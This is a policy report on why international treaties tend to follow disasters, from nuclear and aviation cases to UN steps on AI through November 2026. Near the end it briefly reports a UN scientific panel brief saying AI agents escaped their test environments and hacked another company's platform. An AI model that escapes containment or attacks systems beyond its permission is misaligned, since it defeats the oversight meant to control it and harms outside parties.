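Governments often agree that a danger becomes catastrophic beyond some point, but not on where that point is. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how much this matters in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Students in Germany played in groups of ten for real money. They could discuss a target and make non-binding pledges before each player decided how many chips to contribute to a common pool. If the group contributed at least 150 chips, it avoided a catastrophe that would cost every player €15.

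Most groups avoided catastrophe when they knew the threshold, even if the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed and catastrophe became almost inevitable.

The reason is that a known threshold makes each player's contribution decisive. If the group is a few chips short of 150, a player can save €15 by adding them. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player, but by that stage a chip costs €1. Each player is then better off leaving the cost to others, although the group would benefit from contributing more.

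Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) and found a sharp change in behaviour. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow enough, but almost always failed when it was wider. This suggests that a small gain in scientific knowledge could make agreement possible even if earlier gains had no effect.

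A disaster may help by showing governments that a threshold is closer than they had thought, although it rarely shows exactly where. Chernobyl, for example, showed that one reactor could contaminate a continent, but not how likely the next accident was. The experiments also suggest that uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be hinders cooperation less than uncertainty about how close the threshold is.

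Unlike students playing a game for a few euros, states negotiate with each other for decades, can punish one another through trade, and have scientists who may reduce the uncertainty. The ozone negotiators did not know of a precise threshold either, but they agreed to halve CFC use. They had a trade ban and a powerful company that wanted global rules, and the game had neither. Uncertainty about a threshold is therefore probably most harmful where a treaty relies on voluntary contributions.

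### Consent, secrecy and small budgets

The UN's need for consent and consensus also favours delay, because it gives the most reluctant governments great influence. These are often the governments with the most developed industries, the most technical knowledge and the most to lose. They can also appeal to sovereignty, as several did after Three Mile Island.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. The evidence that could justify a rule before a disaster, such as companies' reports of nuclear incidents or early news of an outbreak, is often held by those the rule would burden. A disaster makes some of it public even against their wishes, because no government can hide something like a radioactive cloud over Europe.

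International bodies also have little money to look for dangers or prepare for them. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, puts the chance of a very large volcanic eruption at one in six per century. Such an eruption could cool the climate for a decade and damage harvests worldwide, but no global fund exists specifically to prepare for it. Relief for disaster victims in other countries is also short of money, despite the American preference for paying after the event. *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024) reports that UN-coordinated humanitarian work routinely lacks 35 to 45 per cent of the money it needs.

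The need for consent and the lack of money explain why it takes so much pressure to get a rule adopted. They also help to explain why ICAO needs less public alarm to change a standard than the IAEA needs to make a treaty. But they can't by themselves explain why governments change their minds after a disaster, because both obstacles are much the same right after it as they were before.

### Harms that nobody has experienced

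People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. This should make them underestimate disasters that have never happened. People also respond weakly to differences in scale. In an American survey from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from ponds polluted with oil. On average, they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

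The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that these two tendencies lead societies to neglect rare, extreme catastrophes in particular. He adds that the threat of legal punishment works poorly against a catastrophe so large that no court or culprit might be left afterwards. If he is right, waiting to learn from experience is most dangerous for risks whose first disaster could be the worst.

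Personal experience of disasters may not make people want prevention. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research by Bechtel and Mannino, who expected Americans in places prone to wildfires or hurricanes to be more willing to pay for preparedness, but found that they were not. The researchers considered whether living through disasters might even strengthen people's belief in relief, because relief is what they usually see. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2026), the published version of the study by Gilens and colleagues, also reports that a majority supports prevention despite a bias towards the present.

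Experiencing a disaster may also have only a temporary effect. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control in their state, where experts had warned of the danger even before the hurricane. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the fall looks steeper than it was, but Healy and Malhotra reasonably take it as a sign that concern faded.

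These findings apply to governments only in part. States employ experts to think about events that have never happened, and the nuclear powers have spent enormous sums preparing for a nuclear war that nobody has experienced. WHO officials hesitated over Ebola in 2014 because they feared the political and economic consequences, not because they could not imagine an epidemic. Psychology probably explains why a government's experts struggle to get a minister's time better than it explains what they believe.

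### Two attempts to plan ahead

UN officials have noticed the pattern and tried to correct it. For the 2023 briefing, Stauffer and colleagues asked experts which of 302 hazards, catalogued by the disaster office and the International Science Council, could escalate into a global catastrophe. From 254 responses, they selected the ten hazards on which the experts agreed most, including pandemics, nuclear winter, war between states, infrastructure failures and toxic algal blooms. A hazard needed only five responses to be considered, so the case for some of the less obvious ones may depend on a few opinions.

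The experts also named climate change and AI, neither of which was in the catalogue. The briefing describes AI as a technology that could make other hazards worse and pose an existential risk of its own.

Stauffer and colleagues found that governments prepare for events of familiar frequency and manageable severity, and that crisis planning tends to be "reactive rather than proactive". They recommended giving more weight to the hazards that could grow the most than to those that occur most often. Yet they illustrated nearly every weakness with a past crisis, such as Hurricane Katrina for overwhelmed emergency services and Chernobyl for a lack of anticipation. Even people arguing for foresight apparently need past disasters to persuade their readers. Their briefing also did not oblige any government to act.

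A more ambitious attempt was the "emergency platform", which Secretary-General António Guterres proposed in September 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. It was a procedure for quickly bringing together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and charities when a crisis spread across the world and affected many sectors at once. Guterres wanted to settle the procedure before the next such crisis, but did not intend to create a permanent body. Hoffman followed the proposal through three drafts of the Pact for the Future, a package of UN reforms that governments were negotiating.

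| Date | How the response would start |
|---|---|
| September 2021, original proposal | Automatically, in a large enough crisis |
| March 2023, policy brief | The Secretary-General decides after consulting governments and other bodies |
| May 2024, draft Pact | The Secretary-General convenes temporary platforms and develops the procedures in consultation with member states |
| July 2024, draft Pact | Similar, with criteria for starting and ending a platform and a reference to "national ownership and consent" |
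| September 2024, adopted Pact | No platform, only a request that the Secretary-General consider ways to improve the UN's response within existing powers |

Less than three weeks before the summit, Hoffman expected governments to agree on some kind of coordination mechanism. In the Pact, which the General Assembly adopted at the summit on 22 September 2024, governments recognised that the world needed a better response to "complex global shocks", but they did not give the Secretary-General the new tool.

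Of the explanations for delay, sovereignty fits this case best. The proposal's main critics were China and the G77, a large group of developing countries. Some feared that the platform would let outsiders interfere in the countries it was supposed to help, or that powerful states would use it only when they were affected themselves. The negotiators responded by adding more references to consent and existing mandates, and finally removed the platform altogether. Attention had also moved on, as the worst of the pandemic was more than two years in the past. Neither money nor voters can have been the main obstacle, because the proposal did not ask for funding and few voters had heard of it.

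The platform may not have been a great loss. Some critics argued that it would duplicate existing arrangements, and that the Secretary-General could already call people together. Guterres had indeed set up a group to coordinate the response to the 2022 food and energy crisis without any such procedure. The platform would also have dealt with disasters that had already begun, not prevented them. But governments were unwilling to agree in advance even on how to hold an emergency meeting, which suggests that they would not readily agree in advance on anything more demanding.

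### The case for waiting

Governments sometimes have reason to wait. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that regulators still face. A new technology is easiest to change while few people depend on it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology may be too widespread to change easily. Early rules can therefore address the wrong danger, or preserve a design that engineers would soon have improved. The Convention on Nuclear Safety omits detailed technical codes partly for this reason.

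Waiting can make sense when governments will soon learn whether a danger is real. Suppose there is an even chance that it is, and a rule to prevent it costs 10. If governments act now, they pay 10. If they wait, they pay nothing if the danger turns out not to be real, and 10 plus the cost of any harm in the meantime if it does. On average, waiting is cheaper as long as that harm would cost less than 10. Waiting is therefore reasonable for dangers that start small and can be reversed, such as a confusing cockpit display, but it is a bad choice for a pandemic.

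The disaster office's catalogue supports the argument in one respect. It carefully listed 302 hazards but left out AI, which the experts surveyed for the 2023 briefing considered one of the two most important omissions. Governments that had written rules only for the listed hazards would have missed AI.

However, governments that wait for a disaster may still choose the wrong danger to act on. Rules written afterwards tend to address the last accident. Psaraftis criticised shipping rules for this, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that the United States may have focused too much on airline security after the attacks of 2001. Public pressure can also leave little time to compare remedies.

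The argument for waiting also holds only if governments use the time to learn. A government that says it needs more evidence but refuses to share incident reports, accept inspectors or pay for monitoring is not really waiting for evidence. These measures are useful even if the first theory about the danger is wrong, and they do not commit anyone to a particular design. Governments can also test a rule before they adopt it, as WHO did in the 1990s with a plan for reporting symptoms that it later abandoned.

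## Which disasters led to international rules, and how strong is the pattern?

Even if governments need a disaster before they agree on a rule, most disasters may still pass without any agreement. People who cite Chernobyl as a precedent tend to assume that the next disaster will also produce rules. Testing that assumption means looking at disasters that led to no rules as well as those that led to famous treaties.

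### The dates side by side

These 21 rules come from nuclear safety, aviation, shipping, health and the cases of early action, plus the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, India. The time from disaster to adoption is in brackets.

| Rule | First serious proposal | Disaster | Adopted | In force | Binding? | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SOLAS convention | After the disaster | Titanic, April 1912 | January 1914 (21 months) | Disputed | Yes | No text until after |
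| Outer Space Treaty | 1963 | None | 1967 | 1967 | Yes | Before any harm |
| Oil spill conventions | After the disaster | Torrey Canyon, March 1967 | November 1969 (32 months) | 1975 | Yes | No text until after |
| Convention on aircraft sabotage | After the disaster | Two bombings, February 1970 | September 1971 (19 months) | 1973 | Yes | No text until after |
| MARPOL protocol | 1973 | Argo Merchant, December 1976 | February 1978 (14 months) | October 1983 | Yes | Proposed early |
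| Article 3 *bis* | 1973 | KAL 007, September 1983 | May 1984 (8 months) | October 1998 | Yes | Proposed early |
| Vienna Convention on ozone | 1981 | None | March 1985 | 1988 | Yes, with few duties | Before any harm |
| Nuclear notification and assistance conventions | 1979 | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 (5 months) | October 1986, February 1987 | Yes | Proposed early |
| Montreal Protocol | 1985 | None | September 1987 | January 1989 | Yes | Measured warning |
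| Plastic explosives convention | After the disaster | Lockerbie, December 1988 | 1991 (about 2 years) | June 1998 | Yes | No text until after |
| Climate convention | 1988 | None | May 1992 | March 1994 | Yes, with no fixed target | Measured warning |
| Convention on industrial accidents | After the disaster | Bhopal, December 1984 | June 1993 (8½ years) | January 1997 | Yes | No text until after |
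| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 1960s | Chernobyl, April 1986 | June 1994 (8 years) | October 1996 | Yes | Proposed early |
| Compulsory ISM Code | After the disaster | Herald of Free Enterprise, March 1987 | 1994 (7 years) | July 1998 | Yes | No text until after |
| Blinding laser protocol | 1986 | None | October 1995 | 1998 | Yes | Before any harm |
| ICAO safety audits | 1997 | None | 1998 | January 1999 | By agreement with each state | Measured warning |
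| Revised health regulations | 1995 | SARS, early 2003 | May 2005 (27 months) | June 2007 | Yes | Proposed early |
| Nuclear safety action plan | After the disaster | Fukushima, March 2011 | September 2011 (6 months) | – | No | No text until after |
| Aircraft tracking standard | After a crash in 2009 | MH370, March 2014 | November 2015 (20 months) | November 2018 | Yes, unless a state opts out | Proposed early |
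| Amended health regulations | After the disaster | COVID-19, January 2020 | June 2024 (4½ years) | September 2025 | Yes | No text until after |
| Pandemic Agreement | After the disaster | COVID-19, January 2020 | May 2025 (over 5 years) | Not yet | Yes, once in force | No text until after |

The median time from a disaster to a binding rule was about 17 months when someone had made a serious proposal beforehand, and about three and a half years when nobody had. With only 14 cases, a slightly different selection would change these figures. Still, the two fastest results, the nuclear conventions of 1986 and Article 3 *bis*, both revived ideas that governments had failed to agree on earlier.

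A ready proposal is probably only part of the reason, because these two agreements required very little of most governments. The health rules adopted about two years after SARS required more, and the Pandemic Agreement, which took over five years, would affect who gets scarce vaccines. The Convention on Nuclear Safety was the oldest proposal, but it took eight years after Chernobyl because it dealt with how governments run their own reactors.

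For several of the early proposals, most of the delay came before the disaster. Seven years passed between the proposal and the disaster for Eklund's nuclear conventions, ten for the ban on shooting down airliners, and eight for the revision of the health rules.

The severity of a disaster has little to do with how quickly a treaty takes effect once states have adopted it. The nuclear notification convention took effect much sooner than Article 3 *bis* partly because it needed far fewer ratifications.

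### Five conditions for a successful warning shot

A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger credible without being that larger catastrophe. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 to find out when warning shots lead to international agreements. It proposed five conditions:

- an existing institution that can bring states together and draft a treaty quickly
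- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political interests that favour cooperation
- a solution that is ready to use

The cases are better chosen than in most such comparisons because they include a serious accident that led to no treaty. The newsletter also says that the conditions overlap and calls them "a rough map of what might matter". This caution is justified because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases are too few to show which conditions mattered.

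An existing international institution helps governments agree on rules after a disaster, but they have also done so without one. Delegates finished the first SOLAS convention within two years of the Titanic sinking, when shipping had no international organisation. The IAEA existed before Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and WHO before the 2014 Ebola epidemic, yet none of these disasters led to a new treaty.

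Knowing exactly what caused a disaster seems less important. Nobody knows why MH370 disappeared, but knowing that an airliner could vanish was enough for ICAO to adopt a tracking standard within twenty months. Governments also agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which The Option Space counts as a success, before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole.

Harm across borders explains the contrast between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl better than any other factor on the list, but it needs a wider definition to fit ships and aircraft. The Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside a Belgian port, yet the disaster contributed to rules for nearly all merchant ships. Ships and airliners visit other countries, so governments have reason to care how foreign companies run them, even if the damage from an accident stays in one place.

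The political condition is the easiest to fit to an outcome that is already known. Relations between the superpowers were very bad in early 1984, and anyone assessing them then would probably have predicted failure, but ICAO's Assembly adopted Article 3 *bis* unanimously. If every treaty counts as proof that interests were aligned, the condition can never fail. A fair test would use what governments said before the disaster, such as their objections in the IAEA's Board in 1979.

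The idea of a ready solution fits the delays fairly well, but The Option Space overstates how ready some solutions were. It says DuPont had already developed profitable substitutes for CFCs, but the company estimated in 1986 that they were about five years away. It also argues that Three Mile Island revealed no gap in international law. Eklund did see one, but governments refused the treaties that would have filled it.

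How SARS is classified also depends on what counts as success. The Option Space classifies it as a warning that led to no new binding treaty, because governments only revised existing rules. But those rules bind nearly every state, and the revision greatly widened what governments must report. If SARS counts as a success, a disaster that killed about 800 people changed the law faster than one that killed millions.

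### The financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19

Wilkinson and colleagues propose four factors instead of five: whether people see an incident as a shared crisis, whether someone has authority to act that others accept, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main players' incentives align. They base these factors on three crises that led to very different responses.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets. Governments made the G20, a group of large economies, the main forum for their response. They also created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the whole financial system, and introduced the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Wilkinson and colleagues say this succeeded because all the major economies suffered losses, the cause was well understood, institutions already existed and officials had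 emergency powers. They also point out that poorer countries had little say in the new rules. This may also have sped up the response, since a small group of rich countries can agree more easily than all the members of WHO.

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks people's files and demands payment to release them. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier, and a researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by buying a web domain. Britain then centralised its response to cyber attacks, but little changed internationally. Chatham House blames the lack of any institution with jurisdiction, but governments may also have seen no need for a treaty because installing an update would have prevented the attack.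 Chatham House gives WannaCry some credit for clarifying which targets states should leave alone, but dates the UN's norms on the subject to 2015, two years before the attack.

Of the three disasters, COVID-19 is the weakest example of the pattern. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that it led to few or no lasting international rules or institutions. They blame the dispute over the virus's origin, a weak WHO and governments that put their own countries first. Their conclusion is too harsh, because the amended International Health Regulations are in force.

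Their list of factors also changes. To explain why the financial reforms succeeded, they add "symmetric harm", meaning that every major power suffered, which was not among the original four. This condition does not fit the other cases well. Chernobyl's fallout landed mainly on Europe, KAL 007 was a single airliner, and both disasters had an obvious government to blame. COVID-19 harmed every major power, but the negotiations still took years.

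In *Is global governance fit for crisis?*, Faude and Abbott also compare the financial crisis with COVID-19 but explain the difference another way. In 2008, formal bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization discouraged governments from abandoning their commitments, while informal ones such as the G20 could improvise. The response to COVID-19 in 2020 included plenty of improvisation, such as COVAX, but few binding commitments to stop rich countries from buying vaccines for themselves first. Both explanations are plausible, but finance and health differ in too many ways for a comparison of one crisis in each to show which is right.

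### Bhopal and a treaty that few states joined

In December 1984 a pesticide factory in Bhopal owned by the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, leaked at least 30 tons of toxic gas. Scroll.in's *Bhopal gas tragedy among world’s major industrial accidents in a century* reports that the leak affected more than 600,000 people and that the government estimates 15,000 died over the years. Its figures come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards.

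According to Down To Earth's *ILO readies convention on safety standards for industry*, ILO officials visited India after the disaster and suggested controls like those in the European Community's Seveso Directive, a law on major industrial accidents. In June 1993, eight and a half years after the leak, the ILO adopted the *Convention (No.174) concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents*, which covers the responsibilities of employers, the rights and duties of workers and the responsibility of exporting states.

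Before the conference, 52 countries had told the ILO that they wanted a convention, and the ILO intended to keep the text flexible so that more could accept it. But *Convention concerning the prevention of major industrial accidents*, from the Dutch government database Overheid.nl, lists only 19 ratifications. The United States, Union Carbide's home country, is missing from the list, as are China, Germany and Japan. The Indian government was keen on the convention in 1993 but did not ratify it until June 2008.

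Bhopal met at least three of The Option Space's five conditions. The ILO already existed, nobody doubted where the gas had come from, and Europe had rules that others could copy. But the gas did not cross a border, and chemical plants, unlike ships, do not move between countries. The case supports the view that governments need a direct stake in how other countries manage a danger.

The number of ratifications slightly understates the response, because members of the European Community already had the Seveso Directive and gained less from joining. The directive does not explain why so few states in Asia and Africa joined.

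### How much of the pattern comes from the choice of cases?

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, called it a "commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulation follows crises and tragedies, and complained that hardly anyone had tested it. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, quoted this complaint but did not test the assertion either. They wanted to know how crises lead to new regulation, so they openly chose oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes that had typically done so. They also mentioned disasters that may have changed little, such as Hurricane Katrina, and an American programme against acid rain that no crisis preceded.

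In *Silver Linings*, Matejova argues that environmental disasters can redirect politics, and uses "some of the most impactful oil spills in recent history" as evidence. Selecting the most influential disasters would make disasters in general seem influential even if most of them changed little.

The 21 rules have the same bias. Fifteen followed a disaster, but most of the 21 are well known, and rules with a dramatic origin are easier to remember. Most of ICAO's thousands of standards probably did not follow a famous crash. Many disasters, including the shooting down of airliners in 1955 and 1973, also led to no treaty.

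When disasters are frequent, new rules can also follow them by chance. Suppose that notable accidents happen at random in an industry, once a year on average, and that governments ignore them when adopting rules. The chance of at least one accident in any two-year period is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent, so roughly six out of seven rules would follow an accident within two years by chance alone.

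Shipping and aviation are close to this situation, but nuclear power is not. If a serious reactor accident happens every 15 years on average, the chance of one happening by coincidence in the five months before a treaty is less than 3 per cent. Timing alone is therefore good evidence that Chernobyl mattered, but it is almost no evidence that an accident led to a rule about ferries. The case that the Torrey Canyon mattered depends on other evidence, such as the IMO resolution that named the ship.

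Even when a disaster prompts a rule, it may only make the rule come sooner. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes an American medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937. Congress passed a new drug safety law the following year. The bill had stalled, but politicians had already settled most of their disagreements about it, so it might well have passed later without the deaths.

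In the strongest international cases (Chernobyl, KAL 007 and SARS), the organisations that adopted rules after the disaster had considered much the same rules before it without adopting them, so the disaster is the most obvious difference. But there are only a few such comparisons.

### What do larger studies find?

In *Good Crises Wasted?*, Heerma van Voss and Lenz followed the budgets and staff of three global organisations that manage risks in health, finance and nuclear safety, from their founding to 2020. After a crisis in an organisation's field, its core budget grew more slowly. The effect was largest three to five years after the crisis, when it reduced annual growth by one to two percentage points.

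They also studied rich countries' payments to WHO from 1990 to 2020. Countries that suffered severe epidemics gave considerably more money for specific purposes, but the increase faded after about two years. After Three Mile Island, the IAEA's Board had similarly welcomed more safety work as long as voluntary contributions paid for it. The research covers only three organisations, and budgets rather than rules, but the results count against the idea that crises make governments generally more willing to strengthen international bodies.

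*COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2021) used the websites of 75 organisations to see what they did between March and June 2020. Twenty-two did nothing or only issued statements, 35 relied on their existing tools, and 18 took on new tasks or created new tools. The IMF, for example, introduced new short-term credit lines, while the World Trade Organization did little more than report on trade flows. Organisations with larger staffs were more likely to expand their work, but those in badly affected fields such as health and trade were not. This suggests an existing institution is most useful if it has enough people, though four months is too short to draw conclusions about treaties.

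Natural disasters do not seem to improve national policy much either. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared how 85 countries scored their own progress on 22 measures to reduce disaster risk, such as early warning, in 2007–11 and in 2011–15. Most countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters improved no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less.

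Individual countries varied widely. Chile and Japan both had far more deaths from natural disasters than usual, but Chile's average score rose by 0.85 points on a five-point scale while Japan's hardly changed. The study's two weaknesses are that governments assessed themselves and that it measured severity against each country's own history, so 21 deaths in Australia counted as almost three times the normal level.

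Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, examined how members of the US House of Representatives voted after five disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez spill. He compared 380 pieces of environmental legislation from 1973 to 2002 with 15 bills that directly followed the disasters. On average, representatives were less likely to support the bills that followed disasters than other environmental bills in the same year. According to a UCLA press release, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), Kahn attributes this to environmentalists using the public attention to propose more ambitious laws, which moderates then opposed. Only one of the disasters, the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, led to a large expansion of regulation, although the disasters did not reduce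 regulation overall.

None of these studies counts international treaties, so they cannot directly show whether disasters tend to lead to international rules. A few disasters could also have had very large effects even if the average effect is close to zero. But if disasters generally made governments more willing to pay for prevention or regulate, at least some of these measures should have shown a clear and lasting increase.

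### Are rules made after disasters any good?

Kahn asked whether public anger after a disaster leads to wasteful rules, or whether it helps ordinary people overcome well-organised polluters. The international record has examples of both. After the Prestige sank, governments agreed in principle to require double sides on bulk carriers, a different type of ship, and dropped the idea sixteen months later. But Chernobyl led governments with large nuclear industries to accept a cheap and sensible duty they had resisted.

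Rules that governments begin to write only after a disaster often address little beyond that disaster. A rule that people have already discussed for years has a better chance of covering the next one. The plastic explosives convention, for instance, covers the type of material used in the Lockerbie bombing, and a bomber can choose another. The revised health regulations, which officials had been working on for years before SARS, are much broader and do not depend on a fixed list of diseases.

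Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, argues that the Security Council, WHO and the European Union have all stretched the limits of their authority during large crises. This can be useful at the time, as when WHO used unofficial reports that the old health regulations did not provide for. But governments that never agreed to such powers may resent them later. WHO's members dealt with this by writing the use of such reports into the new regulations.

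At the other extreme, a government can respond with little more than an announcement. *Policy Shock*, the book that includes the chapter by Balleisen and colleagues, describes responses to crises that range from "cosmetically masking inaction" to tighter standards. The voluntary action plan after Fukushima was between these.

Some rules and institutions created after disasters have lasted. The Financial Stability Board is still at work almost twenty years after the financial crisis, and the nuclear notification convention is still gaining members. Rules are more likely to last if governments can correct them once the alarm has passed. Governments have replaced the SOLAS convention four times, and the 1974 version, which is much easier to amend than earlier ones, is still the main treaty on safety at sea.

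## What has the UN done about AI so far, and what prompted it?

By December 2026 the UN system had been discussing AI for more than twelve years. It had a scientific panel and an annual conference on the subject, but it had adopted almost nothing that states must obey, apart from regulations for cars that steer themselves.

| Date | Step | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Since May 2014 | Talks on autonomous weapons | Nothing so far |
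| November 2021 | UNESCO guidelines on the ethics of AI | Nothing |
| October 2023 | The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI begins work | Nothing |
| March 2024 | The General Assembly's first resolution on AI | Nothing, though it is a political commitment |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Nothing, though governments promised further steps |
| August 2025 | Resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | The UN must run both, but states and companies need not supply information |
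| July 2026 | First Dialogue and first panel report | Nothing |
| September and November 2026 | Security Council meetings on AI | The Council can give binding orders, but these were only discussions |
| 21 November 2026 | New mandate for the weapons talks | Experts must draft a text, which states may reject |
| 23 November 2026 | Guterres proposes a framework for AI risks | Nothing |

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

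An autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Members of the 1980 convention on particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons, which they had used to ban blinding lasers, first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014. They later set up a group of government experts, and in 2019 they agreed on eleven principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. *Autonomous weapons* (2023), a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes the result of nearly ten years of talks as a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limits.

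In October 2023, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, according to Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A few weeks later, 164 states supported an Assembly resolution on these weapons, as ICRC (2024) reports. But the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires consensus, so one objection can stop them.

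The experts made progress in 2026. On 5 September, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC considered the group's draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed starting these negotiations.

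The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough, and its procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules and reports that around 100 countries favour them.

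The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward", but it is a small one. Governments have agreed for the first time to write a text, which will give them something to debate. But the opponents have kept their veto, and governments could still spend years on detailed rules and then leave them voluntary, as they did with the IAEA's nuclear safety codes.

A ban on autonomous weapons has been delayed partly because autonomy is useful in many kinds of weapon and armies at war already want it, whereas the ban on blinding lasers affected only a few weapons programmes. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes activists who say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in some conflicts, though not yet widely. If they are right, armies will have more to lose from a ban the longer the talks continue.

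### From an advisory body to a scientific panel

Guterres could seek advice without governments' permission, and in October 2023 he appointed an advisory body of 39 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), found that seven countries belonged to all seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN, while 118 countries belonged to none.

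The advisory body's recommendations included a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue and a global fund to help poorer countries. It also considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce. The members decided against recommending one for the time being, but wrote that it might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

Governments took up the milder ideas. On 22 September 2024, along with the Pact for the Future, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they promised to create the panel and the dialogue. They took eleven months to settle the details, and the General Assembly adopted the resolution creating both by consensus on 26 August 2025.

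The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant" without prescribing policy. The panel deals only with non-military uses of AI, so the weapons talks cannot rely on it, and it has no right to demand companies' records. The United States still came to think the panel went too far. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

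The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. About 1,500 delegates attended, according to the Chinese business news report *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (每经网, 2026). They discussed AI's opportunities, help for poorer countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Xinhua, 2026) describes many appeals for cooperation but no commitments, the outcome the Assembly had designed the meeting to produce. The next dialogue is scheduled for May 2027 in New York, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026).

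In Geneva, the panel presented its first report, an overview of AI's opportunities, risks and effects that its members had written in three months. Its shorter briefs may matter more. One, published as the General Assembly opened in September 2026, described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments in July and hacked another company's platform. An annual report would have been too late to inform that month's debates. A second brief, published on 22 November, found that AI models work worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and recommended that countries test systems in their own languages.

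### Guterres's last proposals

The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, five weeks before the end of Guterres's term. He asked governments to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports. allAfrica (2026) carries the UN's own account, which has him asking them to "begin discussions", a much easier request to meet. It lists six elements:

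- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support for countries that could not otherwise apply the rules

Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other. Aviation has long worked this way, and the idea requires less of governments than independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the summit's Call to Action focused on investment in AI for poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that AI needs.

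A year is short but could be enough for a modest text. Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol took nine months, after a decade of preparation. Governments have prepared much less for AI, and nobody has said whether the framework would be a treaty, a set of guidelines or something else. Guterres's successor, whom governments had not yet chosen, would also have to take up the idea.

The next day Guterres spoke to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes his argument that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". He wanted AI companies to be held to account too.

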